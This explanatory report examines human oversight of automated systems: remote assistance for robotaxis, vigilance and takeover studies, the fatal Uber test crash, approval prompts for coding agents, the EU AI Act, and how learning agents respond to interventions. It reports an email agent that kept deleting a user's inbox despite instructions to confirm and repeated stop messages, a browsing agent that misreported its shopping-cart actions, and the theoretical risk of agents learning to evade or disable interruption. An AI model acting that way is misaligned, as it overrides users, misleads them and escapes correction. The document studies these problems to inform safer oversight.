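Companies that run driverless vehicles mostly have their remote staff advise the vehicles rather than steer them over a network. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how this works. The table combines their replies with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by his office. All the figures date from February or March 2026.

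| Company | What remote staff can send | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approval of the car's proposal, or a suggestion | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Approval of the car's plan, or another path | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advice, a new path, a short nudge forwards or backwards, and direct control as a last resort | Not disclosed |
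| Waymo | Answers to the car's questions, or a suggested path | Median of 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | An assessment of the scene, or a suggested path | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla is the exception to the rule against remote driving. Its staff can take direct control when the car is moving at no more than 2 miles per hour, and can then drive it at up to 10. According to Tesla's letter, they do this only after everything else has failed, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car forward from a fast lane onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

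Markey's office considers the differences in delay a serious risk. It cites research indicating that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote advice. The companies reply that advice is much less sensitive to delay because the car handles anything urgent. This is convincing when a stopped car needs advice about a blocked road. Waymo reports that an average request takes "a matter of seconds", including the person's time to look and respond, so an extra tenth of a second each way makes little difference. The concern applies more strongly to Tesla, whose cars travel 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds at 10 miles per hour. Tesla says it checks the connection quality before accepting commands, but it did not disclose its delays.

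### Can the car reject bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo says it tests this with every software release, and gives an example in which a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car's sensors could detect the cyclist, so it had independent evidence that the suggestion was unsafe at that moment.

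In a different case, in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described these events in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A month earlier, Waymo had told regulators about a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, during an investigation into its cars passing school buses.

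The car had already stopped, which was the safe action, but a one-word answer led it to move again. A car can easily reject advice that conflicts with what it has detected, but its software sent this question because it could not identify what it had detected with confidence. If the software rejected every "No" in such cases, the question would serve no purpose. A safer rule would be to require stronger evidence for moving than for waiting, such as agreement between two people, though this would leave more cars stopped in the road when there was no bus.

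Markey's office asked whether the agent had seen outdated information because of a slow connection. The NTSB had not determined a cause as of March 3, 2026. The agent was in the United States, so the longer delay from Waymo's centres abroad was not the cause. If the agent misread the picture, a faster connection would not have prevented the mistake.

### How many people are there to help?

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 fleet vehicles and 34 rides an hour per agent on duty. About half of the agents were in the Philippines and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Popa's *California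 bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

These ratios do not show how busy the agents are, because none of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers, and requests per mile have been falling. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent by March 2026, but this does not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

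Average staffing is also a poor guide to delays in a sudden rush. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights across a city and 1,000 cars ask for help at once. If each answer takes ten seconds and all 70 agents are free, the last car waits more than two minutes, even with a perfect connection.

If the connection fails, Waymo's cars can continue driving until they find somewhere to pull over, and the other companies describe similar arrangements. Markey's office argues that this shows how much the cars depend on timely help. It also shows that the cars can manage without help for a while if there is somewhere safe to stop.

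### Which delays can a faster network fix?

The delay between a problem and its correction includes the time it takes for a person or system to notice the problem, for signals to travel, and for the agent to respond. A faster network can shorten only the signals' travel time, and not always, since the speed of light sets the 2.6-second round trip to the Moon. But in the brain-controlled car, equipment and networks caused most of the lag.

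Suppose a remote operator sees a driverless car heading for a closed lane at 65 miles per hour and tells it to stop. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the car travels about 15 metres while the picture and the command are in transit. Cutting the delay to 150 milliseconds each way would save 6 metres. If the operator takes two seconds to notice the closure and decide what to do, the car covers another 58 metres. Under firm braking, at 7 metres per second squared, it then needs four seconds and 60 metres to stop. Better brakes or a lower speed would shorten this braking distance, but a faster network would not.

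In an emergency, the car therefore has to act by itself. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour in Santa Monica braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent became involved after the collision, when they called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

Remote staff can help with slower problems, but Waymo's staff do not watch the cars continuously. They respond when a car sends a request, so the car must detect the problem itself. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Popa reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways from November 11, citing repeated similar incidents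 since May. Waymo said the recent freeway encounters near Burlingame caused no collisions or injuries.

If a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing triggers a request for help, and there is no limit on how long it could take someone to intervene. A company could have people watch the cameras all the time, but they would see very few problems in a shift and might miss a serious one.

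## Can an operator who mostly watches intervene in time?

Some agents have an operator who watches the whole time, with a brake pedal or a stop button in reach. To prevent harm, that operator has to get through five steps before it is too late:

1. *Notice* that something has changed.
2. *Understand* that the agent will not deal with it.
3. *Decide* what to do.
4. *Act* on the input device.
5. Wait for the action to *take effect*.

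A working stop button makes the fourth step easy and the fifth dependable, but it doesn't help with the first three, which often take the longest. A delay at any step has the same effect. A car at 110 km/h, for example, travels about 31 metres for each second before it starts to brake.

Some stop controls fail even when the operator uses them. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, told a software agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. It started deleting her inbox anyway. Yue noticed and sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but the deletions continued. In a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, she wrote that she had to "RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent stopped only when she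 shut down its processes on the computer. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails (OECD, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, 2026).

Yue's input device was a chat window, so her "stop" was one more message for the agent to process. Shutting down the processes worked because it did not depend on how the agent interpreted anything.

### Why it is hard to keep watching

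In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the jobs they do worst. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave the operator whatever they could not automate, which is often the hardest part. Operators lose skill through lack of practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual is happening and they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise on the job.

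Part of her argument came from research on *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something rare. Norman Mackworth was studying why radar operators missed signals. In an experiment he published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, and had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times each half hour. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second, and 27 or 28 percent for the rest of the two-hour session.

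Mackworth's participants knew exactly what signal to look for, and it appeared every two and a half minutes on average, whereas someone supervising a good automated car may wait weeks for a serious mistake and has no list of possible mistakes to watch for.

A driver can watch the road and still not understand what is about to happen. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car approached a stationary vehicle or a garbage bag that it would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of them (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. Many had expected the car to handle it.

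Other studies of automated driving start timing later, when an alert asks the driver to take control. They measure *takeover time*, the time from that alert until the driver takes control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 people in non-urgent situations at motorway speed in a simulator.

| Driver | Takeover time | Distance covered at 110 km/h |
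|---|---|---|
| Median, with no other task | 4.6 s | 139 m |
| Median, while reading | 6.1 s | 185 m |
| Slowest | 25.7 s | 785 m |

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) compared 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* and found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone. Gold and colleagues reported in 2013 that drivers with five seconds' warning decided sooner than drivers with seven, but their decisions were generally worse. All these figures leave out the time an operator needs to notice a problem when there is no alert.

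### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for self-driving tests was travelling at 45 miles per hour through Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit and killed her. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the driver's seat and had been supervising the car for about 19 minutes.

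The timeline combines the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) with two shorter accounts from Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's sensors detect Herzberg |
| 1.5 s | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | The software identifies an imminent collision |
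| About 1 s | Vasquez looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | The car sounds an alert |
| 0.02 s | Vasquez starts to steer |

For most of those 5.6 seconds, the software switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. According to *Blind Spot*, the software restarted its tracking each time, so it never calculated that she was walking into the car's path. When it finally identified the danger, it could not brake hard, and the design relied on the operator to intervene. Because the software's emergency manoeuvres were erratic, Uber's developers had disabled them, and the company had also turned off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

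Vasquez turned the wheel about one second after looking up, which is fast, but she looked up too late to stop. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 45 miles per hour needs about 59 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.9 seconds at that speed. The sensors detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact, so Vasquez had about 2.7 seconds after the detection to notice her and still stop. Even if Vasquez had braked fully the instant she looked up, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 19 miles per hour.

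The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Who was responsible?

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. It called her long distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. Uber had not adequately recognised this risk, assessed its safety risks or supervised its operators. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

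Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the operators in each test car from two to one less than five months earlier, while other companies still used two. The Uber unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the arguments in court. The prosecutor said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer said Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash had been only a matter of time. Police said she was streaming a television show, but her lawyers said she was reading a messaging program that Uber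 employees used for work, while the show played on a different phone on the passenger seat.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who had little control over what a system did but takes the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

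The idea only partly fits Vasquez. She had working brakes and, if she had been watching, enough time to use them. But Uber had made the car's safety depend on one person's attention by removing the second operator and the car's emergency braking. Vasquez was the only one who faced criminal charges. Uber's later changes show that it could have done much more. It made Volvo's warning and braking systems available again during automated driving, and it told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

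### A button in the passenger seat

Some later services gave the person in the car fewer controls. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat, away from the pedals. The touchscreen had buttons to make the car pull over or stop in its lane. In one passenger's video, the monitor used the touchscreen to stop the car when a delivery truck began reversing into its path. Videos also showed monitors resting a hand near the door-open button, which observers took to be another emergency stop.

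These controls can stop the car but cannot steer it around anything, which matters more on a highway than on a slow city street. Tesla later moved the safety monitor to the driver's seat for trips that included highways.

Another option is to have the machine monitor the person. Hobbs and Li describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighter jets, which takes control from the pilot if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It waits until after a pilot would normally have acted, so it rarely interferes. It was credited with saving 13 pilots between 2014 and 2023. Boredom does not affect software, and this system has to detect only one kind of danger, which is much easier than detecting everything that might go wrong on a city street.

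### Approving a software agent's actions

A software agent waits at an approval prompt, so the operator does not have to notice the problem under time pressure, but they still have to understand the request and decide. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation that warned, in a discussion of autonomous weapons, that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes is exercising little judgment.

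Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

A reply to a permission request conveys an average of 0.19 bits of information, and a reply to a plan conveys 0.96, about five times as much. Most commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that people were careless. Testing whether they were checking required showing them a dangerous command.

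Anthropic tested whether people would reject a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. An automatic check, which uses a model to screen each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

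Adding the testers' judgment to the automatic check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, rejecting about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This resembles Mackworth's result, although the people who reached 50 requests may have been those who approved everything quickly from the start.

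The study probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers were not risking their own projects, and some may have assumed that little could go wrong in a test environment. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer the automatic check, which lets its agent work for longer without interruption. But the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that these effects probably don't explain all of it. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them behave safely, but points out that the automatic check still missed 11 percent. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

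### What the prompt shows

Many approval prompts give the operator little information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both).

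Showing the operator more detail does not necessarily help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied a web-browsing agent that displays each step it takes. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, the agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart contained only two.

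The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the display than without it that the agent was right. With so few participants, the size of these effects is uncertain, but they are a reason not to judge a display by how confident it makes its users.

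People may also fail to notice that they are checking less. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 AI users could describe times when they had reviewed an agent's work less carefully, but often they had not realised it at the time.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users of Claude Code tend to stop approving each action and let the agent run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 percent. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

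Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to actively monitoring them. That may be partly true, but the interruption rate does not show how many harmful actions people catch. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures would not include users who had stopped watching.

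To interrupt the agent, the operator also has to notice the problem in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for someone to watch. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than Mackworth's participants could keep up their performance. On complicated tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. If the agent stops at the right moment, the operator doesn't have to spot the problem.

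### Every action, or only the irreversible ones?

The main alternative to constant approval is for the agent to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, July 2026) examined 50 published "loops", which are reusable instructions that let a coding agent work towards a goal, check its own results and decide when to stop. Human approval appeared in 36 percent of them, mostly before actions that were destructive, financial or external, or that affected live systems. Macedo argues that approval belongs before such actions because people trust plausible plans too readily and should focus their attention on the step they cannot undo.

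The 36 percent figure comes from one person's reading of one public catalogue, and a much larger study found far less human approval. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) analysed 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for connecting AI models to services such as email and databases. Only 167 of them (2.8 percent) required a person to approve something before the model's output led to an external action. Even among templates where the output could reach an external service, the share was 3.9 percent. The count includes only clearly labelled approval steps, so it may miss some. Many templates were examples or tutorials, and people may add safeguards before using them for real.

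An advantage of asking about everything is that the agent does not have to judge which actions matter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

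| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model, which asks the user about some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Rules that the user sets in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The model in the second group referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so people in the first two groups saw the same seven. Those who got fewer prompts approved slightly more of these actions, 46 percent compared with 40 percent. So cutting the number of prompts by almost half did not make people more careful. But the study took about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

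The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, regardless of how much they blocked.

Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call that nobody had requested but many people would welcome. In the first group, only 21 percent let it post publicly that they were travelling.

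Asking less often also works only if the software can recognise the actions that matter. Yan built a classifier that sorted an agent's tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and simulated rules to block each kind. The simulated rules missed 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of actions by agents using its models are irreversible. If that is roughly right, a reliable system could drop more than 99 percent of its prompts. But the estimate relies on a model's classification of each action, and it would miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together cause damage.

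Reducing the number of prompts would not be enough, because Anthropic's testers rejected only about one in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Each prompt also has to explain the action's consequences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that the prompt show whether the user can undo the action, and that it add a stronger warning or a second confirmation if not. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that agents could confirm the goal before starting and keep checkpoints so that users can reverse mistakes they missed. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people are more willing to think about a goal than about one more command in a long series.

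For most software work, it is better for the operator to approve the plan, let the agent take reversible actions with backups and an automatic check, and have it stop for a person before anything irreversible. Asking about every action still makes sense when there are few of them and each one matters, as with bank transfers.

Designers should be careful about relaxing these rules automatically. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests that repeated approval of similar actions may show that an agent can safely take them alone. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may also show that the user is tired or in a hurry.

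### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act defines "high-risk" by purpose, and its list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to education. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

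- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

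The stop button is only the last item, and the others cover noticing, understanding and deciding. The phrase "in a safe state" rules out a button that just cuts the power to a machine holding something heavy over a person. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets a minimum for how many faults an overseer must catch or how quickly they must respond. A company could provide a clear display, a trained operator and a working stop button without testing whether the operator notices faults.

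The rule does not apply to every agent in this section. A general coding assistant is not high-risk by default, though it could become so if a company used it to rank job applicants. Cars come under separate EU vehicle legislation, and lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they update it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

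## What does an agent learn from being corrected or overridden?

An override changes what an agent does at that moment and, if the agent is still learning, can also change what it does later. Operators often want this. Someone who pulls a robot arm away from a glass, for example, wants the arm to avoid the glass in future. But the agent may instead learn that it gets less reward whenever the operator steps in, and it could then get more by staying out of the operator's reach or disabling the stop button.

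Most research on this uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trained one of the *Lunar Lander* agents. The agent receives a reward after each action. Later rewards usually count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward n steps away by γⁿ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. Many methods estimate Q(s, a), the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. After each action, the software moves this estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the value of the next state. Over many attempts, a reward at the end of a task raises the values of the actions that led to it. Working out how much each action contributed is called *credit assignment*.

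### Rewards from a button

The operator can supply the reward directly. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict how much the person will approve of each action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It does not add up future rewards, because a person judging a move has presumably already considered where it leads. If nobody presses a key, the agent learns nothing from that moment, since the person may have stopped paying attention.

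A press always comes slightly late. This hardly matters in the video game *Tetris*, where the agent placed less than one piece per second, so a press clearly referred to the latest piece. It matters more in *Mountain Car*, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a steep hill. The agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, so by the time a person reacted to one action, the agent had already taken another. TAMER therefore divides the credit for each press among recent actions:

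credit for an action = ∫ f(x) dx, over the period when the action was under way.

Here x is the time from an event to the key press, and f(x) is the probability density of that delay. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds, and for *Mountain Car* they treated all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. Suppose someone presses the key just as an action ends. That action began 0.15 seconds earlier, so it gets no credit. The action before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

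*Tetris* agents trained by nine people cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best program that learned from the game's own score eventually cleared 586,103 lines, but it learned nothing in its first 500 games. In *Mountain Car*, agents trained by 19 people did better at first than a standard learning algorithm, although a version of the algorithm tuned for longer training caught up after about five attempts. In both tasks, human feedback was most useful for getting a reasonable policy quickly.

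This way of assigning credit depends on the person responding quickly. If someone finds out an hour later that a software agent deleted the wrong folder, then with a 0.6-second window the correction would count against whatever the agent was doing when they pressed the key. An approval prompt avoids this problem because each reply refers to a particular request. An "undo" button could do the same if the software recorded which action it reversed.

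### Learning from takeovers

An operator who presses a key can tell the agent that an action was bad, but not what to do instead. An operator who takes over with a joystick demonstrates a better action, or at least a different one. The simplest way to use this demonstration is to train the agent to copy it, but an agent that only copies has no way to outperform the operator.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, combined takeovers with trial and error in a system called HIL-SERL. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises by itself, and the operator can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a knob that the operator pushes and twists to move the arm. A separate program rewards the robot only if it has completed the task. The robot learns from both the demonstrations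 and the practice.

After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks, which included assembling an IKEA shelf, fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Robots trained only by imitation on the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often on average and took 1.8 times as long.

Rescuing a robot can also reinforce its mistakes. Suppose it grasps a part badly, and the operator takes over, fixes the grasp and finishes the job. Because the attempt counts as a success, the learning algorithm may credit the bad grasp with some of the reward. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and success 60 steps later, that could be as much as 55 percent. This estimate would be fair if the robot had learned to fix the grasp itself, but it is too high if the robot still needs rescuing. The robot may then keep making the same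 mistake.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, developed a method called PACT to correct this. It works as follows:

1. A model learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete.
2. If the estimate falls shortly before a takeover, the software marks that part of the attempt as a probable mistake.
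3. At the moment of takeover, the software compares its estimated value for the robot's action with that for the operator's. The operator's should be higher.
4. If it is not, the software subtracts a penalty from the values it is learning for the marked actions:

penalty = w × [Q(robot's action) − Q(operator's action)].

The weight w is largest at the end of the marked part, where the robot was most clearly going wrong. The method also trains the policy to move towards the operator's action and away from the one the operator rejected.

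Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks, using a real robot arm.

| Result | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Success rate on the hardest task, assembly | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Steps with the operator in control during training | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Average training time | 81 minutes | 63 minutes |

HIL-SERL did much worse here than in its own study. The robot and the tasks were different, and some training runs were much shorter, so the comparison is better evidence of PACT's benefit under these conditions than of how well HIL-SERL can work.

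*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) takes a simpler approach. If the operator takes over during an attempt, only what the robot does on its own afterwards gets credit or blame for the result. This also prevents the opposite mistake of penalizing the operator's corrections because the robot later fails. The robot still learns by imitating the corrections.

Operators do not always provide good examples, though. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience of remote control supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. A takeover is therefore better evidence that something has gone wrong than of what the robot should have done. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*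 (2026) presents a method that learns by comparing the robot's behaviour before and after an intervention, without assuming that the correction was ideal. The paper tests this method on 876 corrections from real users.

A robot can also learn to predict takeovers and avoid them. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) describes a robot hand whose policy accounts for the predicted probability that the operator will step in. The robot can usually lower that probability by making fewer mistakes. However, operators also step in less if they cannot see a mistake or cannot reach the controls, and a record of takeovers does not show why they became less frequent. A robot hand on a laboratory bench has little opportunity to hide its mistakes, but a more capable agent might have more.

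### When an override changes the task

An agent can learn to avoid overrides even if nobody trains it to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, the operator shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside and sort. By trying to keep the robot dry, the operator has accidentally taught it to neglect the more important job, even in good weather.

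In Orseau and Armstrong's model, the operator's signal temporarily switches the agent from its own policy to an *interruption policy*, such as standing still. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still becomes as good as the best policy for the task without interruptions. Such an agent learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent or cause interruptions. The warehouse robot would keep going outside, and the operator would keep bringing it back when it rained.

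The proof requires the interruption signal to fail sometimes during training, because if the operator always stopped the robot at the door, it could never learn what to do outside. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the signal works with probability 1 − 1/√n on the agent's nth visit to a state, which is 90 percent on the hundredth visit and 99 percent on the ten-thousandth. This failure rate would be unacceptable for the emergency stop on a real machine, although it might be acceptable in a simulator.

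Orseau and Armstrong also designed a safely interruptible version of a theoretical agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent reward-seeking agent must resist being shut down.

### Which action does the agent learn from?

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis to other kinds of override. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, assumes that the agent carries out the action its policy chooses. The paper's *modified-action Markov decision process* drops this assumption and adds a rule, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The rule can represent an operator's override, a filter that blocks dangerous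 commands, or a damaged motor.

Learning algorithms respond to this rule in different ways. The warehouse robot example shows why, if we ignore discounting and the time it takes to go outside.

*Q-learning* values the next state according to the best action available there:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states that might come next. The maximum is over all next actions a′. The override rule P_A does not appear in the equation. Carrying a box is the best action outside, so the robot values being outside at 1, however often the operator stops it. Since 1 is more than 0.6, it goes outside.

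*Sarsa* is a similar algorithm that uses the agent's next action instead of the best one. When overrides are possible, "next action" can mean either the one the policy chose or the one the agent carried out. The version that Langlois and Everitt call *empirical Sarsa* uses the action carried out:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from P_A(a′ | π, s′)

Half the time, that action is the operator's shutdown, so being outside is worth only 0.5 and the robot stays inside. Empirical Sarsa therefore anticipates later overrides, but it ignores any override of its current choice, because it compares actions by what each would earn if carried out. The other version, *virtual Sarsa*, uses the action that the policy chose, so it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Orseau and Armstrong had already proposed the same change under the name "Safe Sarsa".

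The last approach compares entire policies by how much reward they actually earn:

π* = argmax E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], with each action drawn from P_A

Here "argmax" means the policy with the highest average total. This approach takes every override into account, including an override of the current action, because each one affects that total.

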